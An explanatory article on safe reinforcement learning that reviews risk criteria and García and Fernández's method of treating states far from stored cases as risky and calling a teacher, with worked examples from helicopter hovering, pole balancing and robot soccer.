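# Using stored cases and demonstrations to keep reinforcement learning agents away from danger

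## Why trial and error is dangerous for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Nobody tells it which action is right, so it uses the scores to shift towards actions that work well. A bad action in a video game loses a few points, but on a robot or in a factory it can break something, and the agent cannot undo the damage.

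Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to limit the damage caused by trial and error. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where the system must also perform reasonably well or respect safety constraints during learning, use, or both. Some methods give the agent knowledge before its first try, either a memory of past situations and what it did in them or recordings of a teacher doing the task. García and Fernández, computer scientists at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, have built algorithms that use both.

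### A helicopter learning to hover

In one test problem, from the 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competition, a simulated helicopter must hover as close as possible to a fixed point despite wind. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) uses a version in which each flight, or episode, lasts 6,000 time steps unless the helicopter crashes first.

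At every step the agent receives the state, a description of its situation. Here the state is twelve numbers that give the helicopter's velocity, position, rate of rotation and orientation. The agent then chooses an action, four numbers that set the controls, and receives a reward, a number that is higher the closer the helicopter is to the point. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state.

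An agent that chased only the next reward would fly badly, because a correction made now may pay off much later. The agent therefore aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The return varies from flight to flight because the wind does, so the usual goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over many flights.

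The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if the agent keeps to its policy. Its close relative Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in that state. The agent knows neither at the start and has to estimate them from experience. Suppose it values its present state at −50. It acts, receives a reward of −3 and ends up in a state that it values at −60. With γ = 0.99, this experience puts the worth of the earlier state at −3 + 0.99 × (−60) = −62.4. The gap between that figure and the old estimate, −12.4, is the temporal-difference error:

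δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new figure. If it moves a tenth of the way, −50 becomes −51.24. Over many flights, these corrections spread the effect of good and bad outcomes from the states where they happened back to the states that led there.

### How exploration brings the helicopter down

These corrections only teach the agent about actions it has tried. If it always took the action it currently rates best, it might never find a better one, so it has to explore, and the common ways of exploring don't account for danger.

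The simplest exploration strategy is epsilon-greedy. With a small probability ε the agent takes a random action, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest estimated value. At ε = 0.01, a full flight of 6,000 steps contains about 60 random commands. A random command may do no harm if the helicopter is level and slow, because the next sensible action can correct it. But sooner or later one will come when the helicopter is tilted or moving fast, and the next action may not be able to correct it. At the start of learning, the other 99% of actions are hardly better, because the agent's value estimates are not yet reliable. García and Fernández warn that epsilon-greedy exploration may crash the helicopter constantly.

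Gaussian exploration is gentler. The agent takes the action it rates best and adds a random change, which it draws from a bell curve. For an action a, the probability density of trying a′ instead is

p(a′) = (1 / (σ√(2π))) · exp(−(a′ − a)² / 2σ²)

The standard deviation σ, or exploration noise, determines how much the agent's trial actions differ from what it already does. García and Fernández call σ the risk parameter. At σ = 0, the agent repeats its current behavior and finds no better action. A larger σ makes the helicopter more likely to drift into states unlike any the agent has encountered.

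Small values of σ can also be dangerous. The simulated helicopter crashes if it moves faster than 5 metres per second along any main axis, strays more than 20 metres from the point, spins faster than two full turns per second about any axis, or tilts more than 30 degrees from its target orientation. If it is already tilted 28 degrees, even a small change to the controls may push it past the limit. The bell curve also occasionally produces changes much larger than σ. Each flight involves 24,000 random draws (four control numbers at each of 6,000 steps), and about 65 of these will lie more than three standard deviations from the intended action.

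Amodei and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that cleverer exploration can be more dangerous, because an agent that follows one coherent but bad plan for a long time may do more harm than one that acts at random. They also describe the usual remedy of hard-coding rules against known dangers, such as one that overrides the agent and makes a helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but nobody could list everything that might go wrong for an agent that runs a power grid.

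### Error states and the risk of reaching one

A crash is an example of an error state, which Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) define in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* as a state that is undesirable or dangerous to enter. In García and Fernández's version, an error state ends the episode with damage to the agent, the learning system or something outside it. A flight that runs its full 6,000 steps ends in a non-error state.

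Geibel and Wysotzki then define the risk of a state s under a policy π, written ρ^π(s), as the probability that an agent starting in s and following π ends in an error state. Error states have a risk of 1 and harmless end states a risk of 0. The risk of every other state depends on the policy. For example, a helicopter 18 metres from its target point and drifting outwards has a low risk under a policy that brakes well, but a risk close to 1 under one that does not brake.

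This probability can be written as an expected sum of penalties. The agent receives a penalty of 1 when it enters an error state and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, the penalties for each flight add up to 1 or 0, and the average total over flights is the probability of a crash. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 would add less than 0.01 to the total. Because the value is also an expected sum, the agent can learn the risk in the same way, from temporal-difference errors.

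Suppose every risk estimate for the helicopter starts at zero. While it stays in the air, each cost is 0 and the estimate for the next state is 0, so the error is also 0, and the agent learns nothing about risk from any number of safe flights. When it crashes, the estimate for the state just before the crash rises by a fraction, perhaps to 0.1. In the basic one-step method, the estimates for earlier states rise only on later flights through the same region. The agent therefore has to crash repeatedly before its estimates are good enough to help it avoid crashes.

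García and Fernández measured this in their 2012 experiments. They ran a version of Geibel and Wysotzki's learner that rates each state by ξV(s) − ρ(s), where the weight ξ sets how much value counts against risk. On the helicopter task, with ξ at 0 or 0.01, the learner took until about episode 3,000 to learn the risk function, and crashes fell considerably only after that. On a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, a learner that rated states by risk alone needed about 6,000 episodes. Both learners had a head start because they began with a safe policy. The exact counts deserve some caution, because García and Fernández had invented a competing method and had to adapt Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm from finite sets of actions to continuous ones. But the order of events, with crashes falling only after the learner had learned the risk function, does not depend on the exact counts.

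A reward that falls as the helicopter drifts gives the agent some warning before it crashes, and a simulator lets it crash without damaging a real helicopter. But in both cases the designer has already put knowledge of the danger into the system. García and Fernández conclude that in a high-risk environment an agent cannot avoid every undesirable state without some knowledge from outside its own interaction with the world. That seems right, though a little knowledge may be enough. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. That person needs very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer.

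### Three meanings of risk

Many authors in this literature use "risk" to mean variability rather than the chance of a crash: a policy is risky if its return varies widely between episodes. An agent can account for this kind of risk by maximising the expected return minus some multiple of its variance. But variance is a poor measure of danger, because it penalises unusually good flights as heavily as unusually bad ones and can understate rare disasters. A helicopter that flies into the ground at step 50 of every flight, with the same reward each time, has zero variance in its return but a risk of 1 in Geibel and Wysotzki's sense. Geibel had already distinguished the two notions in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (2001).

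Others judge a policy by its worst possible return. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Matthias Heger, who introduced this criterion to reinforcement learning in 1994. In it, one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a second has 310 + 2γ, so an agent that compares averages prefers the first. But the first policy can return as little as 44 + 2γ, while the second always returns at least 310 + 2γ. Almost anyone would give up one point of average return to avoid a possible loss of 266.

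The criterion seems less sensible when the worst outcome is very unlikely. Heger's learning rule keeps the lowest estimate it has made for each action, so one freak result counts against that action permanently. Chris Gaskett tested the rule in 2003 on a simulated walk along a cliff and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. If some gust is strong enough to crash the helicopter under any policy, the worst case gives the agent no basis for preferring one policy to another.

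For an agent that can wreck itself, the most important definition of risk is the chance of entering an error state. It measures how likely a crash is, regardless of how much the returns vary. Its drawback is the circularity described above. García and Fernández's own algorithms still aim to avoid error states, but they judge danger by how far a state is from the stored states, which they can compute without any crashes.

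### Changing the goal or changing the exploration

In their 2015 survey, García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning methods by what they change. Some methods change the optimisation criterion, the quantity the agent tries to maximise. The alternatives include worst-case criteria, criteria that trade return against risk, and constrained criteria, which maximise return while keeping some other quantity within a limit. Others keep the criterion and change how the agent explores, using either a risk measure to guide its choice of actions or outside knowledge. García and Fernández admit that the two groups are not sharply separated, since an agent with a different criterion will also explore differently.

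The constrained criterion has since become the prevalent formalism, according to Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. The agent receives a cost alongside each reward and must find the policy with the highest expected return whose expected total cost stays under a set limit. A common method subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, raising the weight while the total cost is over the limit and lowering it when the total is under. Geibel and Wysotzki's risk can be expressed this way by setting the cost of a failure to 1 and the limit to the highest acceptable probability of failing. Kushwaha and colleagues also cover stricter limits that must hold at every step, which they describe as much harder to learn under.

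A limit on expected cost does little to protect the first flights, though. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such methods guarantee safety, in probability, only once learning has converged. Methods from control engineering can protect each step, but they usually need an accurate model of the system or hand-made safety functions, and they may explore too cautiously. Safety filters, which restrict what the agent may try, are a modern counterpart to the exploration branch of the 2015 survey. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) contrasts them with methods that only allow failures up to a limit. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists no intrinsic guarantees for reinforcement learning without a model of the system, and it treats learning from an expert's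 demonstrations as a separate family of methods.

### What a teacher can do

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from a teacher doing the task. The teacher may be a person or a simple controller and need not be an expert. García and Fernández distinguish between using demonstrations to start the learning, to supply a policy, and to guide exploration during learning.

A teacher who starts the learning gives the agent initial estimates, so that it does not begin by acting at random. The winners of the 2009 helicopter competition, José Antonio Martín H. and Javier de Lope, evolved a population of neural networks. They put copies of crash-free teachers into the first generation and allowed only slight changes from one generation to the next. But once an agent explores beyond its teacher's examples, it reaches states it has no information about, and the chance of damage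 rises sharply.

An agent can also derive its whole policy from demonstrations. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng recorded a teacher flying a helicopter, fitted a model of the helicopter's dynamics to the recordings, computed a good policy in the model and then tested it on the real helicopter. Most of the learning happens offline, where the helicopter cannot crash. The resulting policy can surpass the teacher, but it depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations.

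Amodei and colleagues list six routes to safe exploration: risk-sensitive criteria, demonstrations, simulation, exploration within safe bounds, oversight by a trusted policy and oversight by humans. They suggest that expert demonstrations might remove the need to explore altogether. If not, the demonstrations could provide a baseline policy, and the agent could explore only a limited distance away from it.

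A teacher can also advise the agent while it learns. Some teachers step in whenever they see fit, which means that somebody has to watch the agent constantly. In other methods the agent asks for help, and the results depend on when it asks. In Jeffery Clouse's 1997 method, the agent asked when its estimates for the best and worst actions were nearly equal, on the theory that it was then unsure what to do. This rule works poorly in a maze, because most actions there really are about equally good. It is also a poor fit for flying a helicopter, because an agent can have a firm but mistaken preference in a state it has never seen, and then it won't ask for help.

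García and Fernández have the agent ask for help when a state is unfamiliar, much as a person wants help in a new situation. To recognize an unfamiliar state, the agent needs a record of the situations it has met and a way to compare the current one with them. García and Fernández took both from case-based reasoning, where each case stores a situation and the action taken in response.

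## Case-based reasoning and its first uses in reinforcement learning

Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing what worked. It grew out of Roger Schank's work at Yale on how new situations remind people of earlier ones. The first program of this kind was Janet Kolodner's CYRUS (1983), which answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. Over the next ten years, researchers built similar programs for medicine, law, engineering and cooking, under several competing names. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) gave the field a common framework, and several of the researchers who later brought cases into reinforcement learning started from it.

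One of their examples is a drilling engineer who has experienced two blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well. When a similar combination of measurements appears, the engineer remembers an earlier blowout and a mistake made during it, and avoids repeating the mistake. People can therefore use remembered cases to recognize what to avoid as well as what to do, without a general theory of blowouts.

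### What a case contains

A case holds at least a description of a problem and its solution, and many programs store more. CASEY, which Phyllis Koton built at MIT to diagnose heart failure, also keeps the causal explanation behind each diagnosis. Other programs keep the reasoning that led to a solution, including failed attempts, so that they can replay it on a new problem.

Case-based programs often also use general knowledge, which covers the whole domain rather than one episode. For a medical program, this could be a model of anatomy or a set of rules. General knowledge helps a program identify which similarities matter, such as symptoms rather than hair colour, and adjust an old solution to a new problem. A program can also use it when the stored cases aren't enough. If they don't give CASEY a correct diagnosis, it works one out from a causal model of the heart, which is slow, and stores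 the answer as a new case. García and Fernández's agent similarly turns to its teacher when its stored cases aren't enough.

Instance-based learning does not use this background knowledge to guide its comparisons, so it needs a relatively large number of instances. Each instance is usually a plain list of numbers with a label, and the program gives a new item the label of the most similar instance. Aamodt and Plaza count instance-based learning as case-based reasoning in the broad sense. In their stricter sense, a case has more information and structure than a list of numbers, and the program can adapt an old solution instead of copying it.

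By the stricter standard, a helicopter's case base is closer to instance-based learning. Each case is twelve numbers for the state, four for the action and an estimate of the return, with no explanation of why the action worked. The agent therefore depends heavily on how it measures similarity. Even a simple measure includes some general knowledge, since someone has to decide how many degrees of tilt equal a metre of drift.

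### One problem through four steps

Aamodt and Plaza describe case-based reasoning as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. They give the example of a doctor whose patient reminds him of someone he treated two weeks ago. Suppose the new patient is a child with a cough and a fever. To retrieve a case, the doctor identifies the relevant features, recalls patients who shared enough of them and chooses the closest match, an adult with pneumonia.

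He then reuses the old solution. He can copy the diagnosis, but he has to adapt the dose because a child weighs less than an adult.

Revising a solution means testing it and repairing it if it fails. The test can take place in the real world or in a model, or a teacher can judge the solution. The doctor might ask a senior colleague before writing the prescription. Otherwise the treatment itself is the test, and the result may take from a few hours to several months to appear. If the child doesn't improve, the doctor looks for the reason and changes the treatment.

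The last step is to retain whatever may be useful later. The doctor may remember the child as a separate case or broaden the old case to cover both patients. A program that can't wait for the result can store the case at once, as long as it marks the case as not yet evaluated.

Storing failures is also useful. CHEF, Kristian Hammond's recipe-planning program, tests each recipe in a simulation. When a recipe fails, CHEF works out the cause and adds steps to prevent the failure. It also stores the kind of situation that led to the failure, so it can predict the same problem in later recipes.

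### The same steps in a control loop

A controller can go through this cycle at every time step. On the helicopter, the agent retrieves the case in the case base that is nearest to the current twelve numbers. It reuses the case by sending the stored control settings to the helicopter, with or without a small change. It then observes the reward and the next state and revises its estimate of the action's value. Finally, it adds a new case if the situation was unfamiliar, or replaces the stored action if the new one did better.

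Babcock (2000) built a controller of this kind for a ball rolling on a tilting beam. The controller adapts an action from the case base, applies it, observes the outcome and stores the experience. It switches to neural networks in regions where it has gathered enough data and uses its cases elsewhere.

The doctor can consult a colleague before treating the child, and CHEF can test a recipe in simulation, but a controller with neither a teacher nor a model has to take an action to find out whether it was a good one. If the helicopter has tilted 28 degrees and the nearest case comes from a tilt of 20, the stored correction may be too weak, and the agent would then revise the case only after the helicopter had crashed.

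Aamodt and Plaza also say that evaluation usually happens outside the program, because it involves applying the solution to the real problem. But many of the programs they describe only advised people. One at Lockheed in Palo Alto helped staff decide which aircraft parts to heat together in a large oven, and the staff could ignore a bad suggestion. Nobody can check 6,000 helicopter commands one by one during a flight, and real-time strategy games also leave little time to check a finished plan. *On-Line Case-Based Planning* (Ontañón, Mishra and colleagues, 2010) describes a program built for one such game that alternates between planning and acting and adapts its plans as it goes.

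A controller also has more trouble judging the outcome. The doctor can usually tell whether a treatment worked, but a helicopter may crash because of a command from 50 steps earlier, and the crash doesn't show which command caused it. Reinforcement learning already has a tool for this problem, the temporal-difference error. The two methods work well together because the learner can use the case base as its memory and revise the cases using this error.

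### Estimating values in continuous problems

One early use of cases in reinforcement learning was to handle large numbers of possible states. Dividing each of the helicopter's twelve measurements into ten ranges would give a trillion combinations, and a full flight visits at most 6,000 of them. The agent therefore needs a function approximator, a rule that estimates the value of an unfamiliar state from what the agent knows about other states.

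*Experiments With Reinforcement Learning in Problems With Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Santamaria, Sutton and Ram, 1998) described three such approximators. The CMAC uses overlapping grids, another uses stored instances, and the third uses stored cases. All three spread the value of a single experience across similar states and actions. The approximator can also have a finer resolution in important regions, which makes its estimates more accurate there. Santamaria and colleagues tested these ideas on swinging up a pendulum and on the double integrator, a standard control problem in which the controller moves an object by setting its acceleration. Thomas Gabel and Martin Riedmiller applied case-based value estimates to robot soccer in 2005.

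### Carrying experience from one battle to another

Cases can also carry experience over to a new task, which is called transfer learning. Sharma, Holmes and colleagues (2007), in *Transfer Learning in Real-Time Strategy Games Using Hybrid CBR/RL*, built an agent named CARL to play MadRTS, a commercial war game developed for military simulations. Each case in CARL describes the state of the battle with five numbers, such as the average health of the agent's troops and the share of territory the agent owns. The case also contains an estimated value for each of four tactics (attack, explore, retreat and conquer the nearest territory) and a measure of how much the case contributed to recent decisions.

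To value a tactic in a new situation, CARL averages the estimates from nearby cases and gives closer ones more weight. A case at distance d has the weight

K(d) = exp(−d² / τ²)

where τ determines how quickly the influence of a case fades with distance. Suppose τ is 0.2 and CARL finds one case at distance 0.1 and another at 0.2. Their weights are 0.78 and 0.37. If the nearer case values attacking at 6 and retreating at 4, while the other values them at 3 and 8, the averages are 5.04 for attacking and 5.28 for retreating. CARL would retreat, although the nearest case favours an attack.

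After each decision, CARL uses the temporal-difference error to correct the estimates in the cases that contributed to the decision. It adds a new case only if the nearest existing one is further away than a set threshold, which keeps the case base from filling up with near-duplicates.

Sharma and colleagues trained CARL on one map and then measured how well it learned on another. They scored each game out of 11, based on troop health, survivors, enemy losses, territory and speed. On a map with at least one and a half times as many territories, buildings and enemy troops, the experienced agent averaged 2.6 points more than a beginner over the first ten games. On a second map, which split the agent's army into two distant groups, the early advantage was 2.0 points, but the beginner had caught up by the end of 100 games.

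A safe learner most needs an advantage early on, when it knows least and is most dangerous. But CARL had no protection against disaster. It started with a high rate of random exploration, and a game could end with the death of all its troops. This did not matter to the experiment because the agent could start another game.

### Using cases as hints

Bianchi, Ros and López de Mántaras (2009), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning by using Case Based Heuristics*, used cases to suggest actions to a learner. Their learner uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates Q(s, a) for an agent that acts optimally after its first action. When the current state resembles a stored case, the algorithm adds a bonus H to the action that the case recommends:

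H(s, a) = max Q(s, ·) − Q(s, a) + η

Here max Q(s, ·) is the highest value of any action in state s, and η is a small positive number. Every other action gets a bonus of zero. The agent usually picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ξH(s, a), where ξ sets the weight of the bonus, but sometimes it picks an action at random.

Suppose a robot soccer player values shooting at 12, passing at 10 and dribbling at 3, and the case recommends dribbling. With η = 1, the bonus is 12 − 3 + 1 = 10. If ξ is also 1, dribbling scores 13 against 12 for shooting, so the player dribbles. The bonus affects only the choice of action, and the agent still updates its Q-values from the rewards it receives, as in ordinary Q-learning.

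Bianchi and colleagues tested this in a simulator of four-legged robot soccer, with two attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper. They wrote 34 cases and used the symmetry of the field to turn them into 136. The attackers received 100 points for a goal and lost 100 if the ball went out or the goalkeeper touched it. After each learner had practised for 1,000 trials, the researchers recorded how its attacks ended. They also tested the case base without learning, and a version of the learner whose only hint was to head for the goal when holding the ball.

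| Method | Goal | Narrow miss | Blocked | Out of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning alone | 2% | 2% | 22% | 74% |
| Q-learning with one simple rule | 16% | 4% | 20% | 60% |
| Cases alone | 35% | 5% | 38% | 22% |
| Q-learning with cases | 40% | 7% | 36% | 17% |

Most of the benefit came from the cases, which scored 35% without any learning. The extra five points from learning may be partly luck, because the learners' figures are averages over only 100 trials. The comparison with the simple rule is also unclear, because Bianchi and colleagues report that the two kinds of hint gave comparable results after the 300th practice trial, which is hard to reconcile with final scores of 40% and 16%. These doubts matter little for the comparison with plain Q-learning, which both case-based methods beat by a wide margin. Plain Q-learning had not converged after 10,000 trials.

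The drop in balls out of play, from 74% to 17%, was measured after the players had been trained, so it doesn't show that they learned safely. Each ball out of play carried a penalty, but nothing limited how many the players could lose during training. The cases were meant to make learning faster.

Bianchi and colleagues argue that wrong cases do no lasting harm, because the reinforcement learning component will find the best solution anyway. That may be good enough for soccer. However, the convergence proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. This makes the guarantee close to useless for an agent that can wreck itself, such as one flying a helicopter, because it would have to try the actions that cause a crash.

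### Imitating other players

Michael Floyd and Babak Esfandiari used cases to imitate players in simulated soccer and other games. A program records what a player perceives and how the player responds. In a new situation, the imitator looks for similar recordings and copies the action. It needs no reward, and it doesn't have to explore, which removes one source of danger. But it also can't discover that a different action would have worked better. García and Fernández's algorithm PI-SRL starts with this kind of imitation and then tries actions close to the copied ones.

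### Were García and Fernández the first?

García and Fernández claim that they were the first to use case-based reasoning and reinforcement learning together for safe exploration. A list of earlier combinations in Bianchi and colleagues offers a partial check. Besides the work by Sharma and colleagues and by Gabel and Riedmiller, it includes:

- Chris Drummond (2002), who stored pieces of old value functions to speed up learning on new tasks
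- Li and colleagues (2002), who used reinforcement learning to build a case base for a robot's path planning
- Juell and Paulson (2003), who used reinforcement learning to improve the measure of similarity between cases
- von Hessling and Goel (2005), who turned what an agent had learned into cases that it could reuse on other versions of the same problem
- Auslander and colleagues (2008), who stored whole policies so that an agent could adapt quickly when conditions changed

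Bianchi and colleagues don't describe any of these as an attempt to make exploration safer. This supports the claim but doesn't settle it, because the list ends in 2009, three years before García and Fernández published PI-SRL. The list may also be incomplete, since its purpose was to distinguish one new method from earlier ones.

The claim is also fairly narrow, because several of the ideas already existed. CHEF used past failures to predict new ones, and CARL measured the distance to the nearest case before storing another, but only to control the size of the memory. García and Fernández also used that distance to judge whether the agent was in danger.

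## Distance from stored cases as a measure of danger

García and Fernández classify every state as known or unknown by its distance to the nearest stored case, and the agent treats unknown states as risky.

### Known and unknown states

In the 2012 version of the method, a case has three parts:

c = ⟨s, a, V(s)⟩

A case consists of a state s that the agent has experienced, the action a that goes with it, and V(s), the estimated return from s onwards. The case base is the set of all these cases.

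When the agent enters a new state q, it looks for the case with the nearest state. It measures nearness by Euclidean distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance extended to any number of variables:

d(q, s) = √((q₁ − s₁)² + (q₂ − s₂)² + … + (qₙ − sₙ)²)

If two helicopter states differ by 3 in one variable and by 4 in another, and agree in the remaining ten, they are 5 apart.

A state is known if the nearest case is no more than a distance θ away, and every other state is unknown. The number θ is the density threshold. García and Fernández use it to define a risk function:

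ϱ(s) = 0 if the distance from s to the nearest case is less than θ

ϱ(s) = 1 otherwise

The agent acts on the nearest case in a known state and asks the teacher in an unknown one. (The two definitions disagree about a state exactly θ from the nearest case, which is known but has a risk of 1. This hardly matters, because continuous measurements almost never fall exactly on the boundary.)

The value of ϱ depends only on which cases the agent has stored, unlike Geibel and Wysotzki's similar-looking ρ, which is a probability of crashing. If the agent adds a case for its current state, ϱ drops from 1 to 0, although the helicopter is in just as much danger as before.

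García and Fernández define a case-based policy as safe if an agent that follows it from any known state reaches only known states that are not error states. They also assume that the known region contains no error states, so an agent with such a policy avoids error states by staying in that region.

This definition is demanding because a policy fails to meet it if even a single gust carries the helicopter out of the known region. It also covers only the unmodified policy, so the helicopter can still leave the region once the agent adds random changes to its actions. Nobody can test a helicopter policy from every known state, so the evidence that a particular policy is safe comes from test flights without a crash.

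### Setting the threshold

The right value of θ depends on the task. García and Fernández use 0.01 for parking a car, 0.02 for balancing a pole on a cart, 0.3 for the helicopter and 100 for running a simulated company. In each task they run the teacher, record the states it passes through and take the mean distance between successive states:

θ = (d(s₁, s₂) + d(s₂, s₃) + … + d(sₙ₋₁, sₙ)) / (n − 1)

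Suppose a teacher drives a robot along a track and its positions at successive time steps are 0, 0.8, 2.0 and 3.0. The robot has moved 0.8, 1.2 and 1.0, so θ is 1.

This makes θ roughly the distance the system covers in one time step, so the alarm sounds when the agent makes about one normal-sized move from a stored state in an unfamiliar direction. With a much smaller θ, the agent would keep calling the teacher even on the teacher's own route, because it would often land between two stored positions. If θ were three times as large, the agent could go about three steps astray before the alarm sounded.

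However, the amount of warning that one step gives depends on how fast the controller runs and how fast the teacher drives. If the controller ran twice as fast, the robot would cover about half the distance in each step, so θ would also halve and the agent would call for help sooner after leaving the route. A teacher that drives faster takes longer steps, which makes θ larger and lets the agent stray further. Because θ is an average, some ordinary steps are longer than θ, like the step of 1.2 on the track.

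García and Fernández offer the formula as a heuristic that worked in their four tasks. Its main advantage is that the designer can compute θ without putting the agent in danger. García and Fernández (2019) point out in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that tuning the settings by trial and error would cause the failures that the settings are supposed to prevent.

### From unfamiliar to risky

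To trust its memory in known states, the agent relies on three premises:

- Nearby states have similar best actions.
- Similar actions in similar states have similar effects.
- No known state is an error state.

If all three hold, the agent has not crashed, and the action in the nearest case should suit the current state and have about the same effect as before.

García and Fernández assume that the best action in a state never leads to an error state. But the first cases in the case base come from a teacher whose performance they assume to be far from optimal, so the assumption doesn't guarantee that the actions in them are safe. At this stage, the agent needs an action that is safe in one state to be safe in nearby states as well.

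The premise can fail near an obstacle, even for best actions. In the parking task, an obstacle stands between the car and the garage, and the car can go round either side. The best action may be to steer left in one position and right in another that is almost identical. An agent that averaged the two actions would drive straight at the obstacle. García and Fernández's agent avoids this mistake because it copies only the nearest case. They report that their algorithm coped with the sharp changes in value around the obstacle.

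The premise about similar effects holds only if the system behaves smoothly, and García and Fernández acknowledge that some systems don't. When a robot pushes a cup across a table, each push has much the same result until the cup reaches the edge, where a similar push makes it fall.

Two situations can also differ in ways the state doesn't include. The helicopter's twelve numbers leave out the wind, so the agent can be at a distance of zero from a stored case and still get a different result from the same command. García and Fernández ran a related test on the parking task, where the agent had learned its cases while random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1 affected the steering. When they raised this to 0.3, the agent repeatedly hit the wall, even with the same cases and no exploration noise of its own, because the car no longer responded to the steering in the same way.

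These premises give the agent a reason to trust its actions in known states, but they don't show that unknown states are dangerous. The abstract of the 2019 paper describes the risk function as a way to identify the probability of failure, but García and Fernández make a weaker claim in the body. They explain that an unknown state need not be dangerous, though trouble is more likely there because the agent doesn't know what to do.

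The argument supports only the weaker claim, which is enough to justify asking for help if the teacher knows better than the agent. García and Fernández assume that the teacher's advice in an unknown state is at least safer than a random action, but not that it always prevents a crash.

### A cliff inside the known region

The premise that no known state is an error state can fail even if every stored case is safe. Suppose a robot moves along a line and has cases at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The threshold θ is 1, and a cliff edge lies at 5.5, so every position beyond 5.5 is an error state. Position 5.8 is 0.8 from the case at 5, so the rule counts it as known and gives it a risk of 0, although the robot has already gone over the edge. The rule would not signal danger until the robot reached 6.

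The problem is that the known region extends by θ from each case in every direction, and the case at 5 is only 0.5 from the edge. It is easy to work out how far away the cases have to be. An error state e is known if at least one case lies within θ of it. To keep every error state out of the known region, we therefore need

d(sᵢ, e) > θ for every case sᵢ and every error state e

In the example, the case at 5 violates this condition. Deleting it makes the robot safer, even though it accurately records a safe position. The nearest case to the cliff is then the one at 4, which is 1.5 from the edge, and the known region ends at 5.

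We could also lower θ to 0.4, but then the robot would treat the middle of each gap between cases, such as position 2.5, as unknown. To close the gaps, it would need cases no more than 0.8 apart. Needing more cases is a problem in large tasks, where the case base can become too big to search in time. García and Fernández suggest raising θ for such tasks, but warn that this may hurt performance. Raising θ also pushes the boundary of the known region towards any nearby error states.

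The condition keeps error states out of the known region, but it doesn't ensure that the agent gets a warning before it reaches one. With the case at 5 removed, the last case is at 4, and a robot at 4.9 is still in a known state. A step of 1 would take it to 5.9, across the unknown strip between 5 and 5.5 and over the cliff. If the robot can move at most m in one step, every error state has to be more than θ + m from every case. With θ and m both equal to 1, the cliff would have to be beyond 6. A helicopter needs even more room because it can't stop within one step.

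The agent cannot check either condition because it doesn't know where the error states are. García and Fernández present this as a strength of their method, since nobody has to identify the error states in advance. That is an advantage when nobody knows the limits, but if the designers know them, as with the simulated helicopter, it would be sensible to check the cases against them.

García and Fernández accept that their algorithm cannot avoid every failure if the known region borders the error states, because exploration would then often lead into them. They found that the number of failures depended on the distance between the two regions. In the pole-balancing task, some of the first known states were close to the point where the pole falls. The reward favours an upright pole, so the known region gradually shrank towards the centre and away from danger. In the high-risk runs, 126 failures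 occurred in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the next 8,000, so the failure rate fell by more than half. In the helicopter task, the known region was far from the crash limits from the start.

In the parking task, however, the reward moved the known region towards danger as the agent improved, because the quickest routes to the garage pass close to the obstacle. The distance rule can therefore become less reliable as the agent learns if the best behaviour is near an error state.

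García and Fernández propose extending the method so that the agent explores more boldly when its known region is far from any error state and more cautiously when it is close. They also propose that the agent could detect known states that lead directly to error states. Both extensions seem useful, but they would require some information about where the error states are, and the distance rule was designed to work without it.

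### False alarms and missed dangers

The robot on the line can make two kinds of mistake. Here are four positions, with the original six cases and θ at 1:

| Position | Distance to nearest case | Verdict | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.4 | known, risk 0 | safe |
| −1.5 | 1.5 | unknown, risk 1 | safe |
| 5.8 | 0.8 | known, risk 0 | over the cliff |
| 6.5 | 1.5 | unknown, risk 1 | over the cliff |

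At −1.5 the robot is on solid ground, but it calls the teacher because it has never been there. At 5.8 it has fallen but does not call the teacher. Changing θ reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. With θ at 2, the robot would no longer call the teacher at −1.5, but the known region would extend to 7. With θ at 0.4, 5.8 would be unknown, but so would 2.5.

After a false alarm, the agent takes the teacher's safe but mediocre action and may gain a new case. Missing a danger is much worse because the agent may destroy the helicopter. It therefore makes sense to choose a threshold that produces too many alarms rather than too few.

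But a human teacher may tire of being asked for help often. On an average flight in the 2019 experiments, the binary rule classed about 667 of the 6,000 states as unknown. García and Fernández used automatic controllers as teachers because a person might have to answer a question every few seconds for hours. They also cannot tell how many of the 667 requests for help were necessary, because the teacher took over each time.

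The reported false positives and false negatives are counted against the threshold θ. Because θ itself defines which states are known, the binary rule is a perfect classifier by this measure. The counts show how far a different rule departs from the threshold, but they do not measure how well the threshold separates safe states from dangerous ones.

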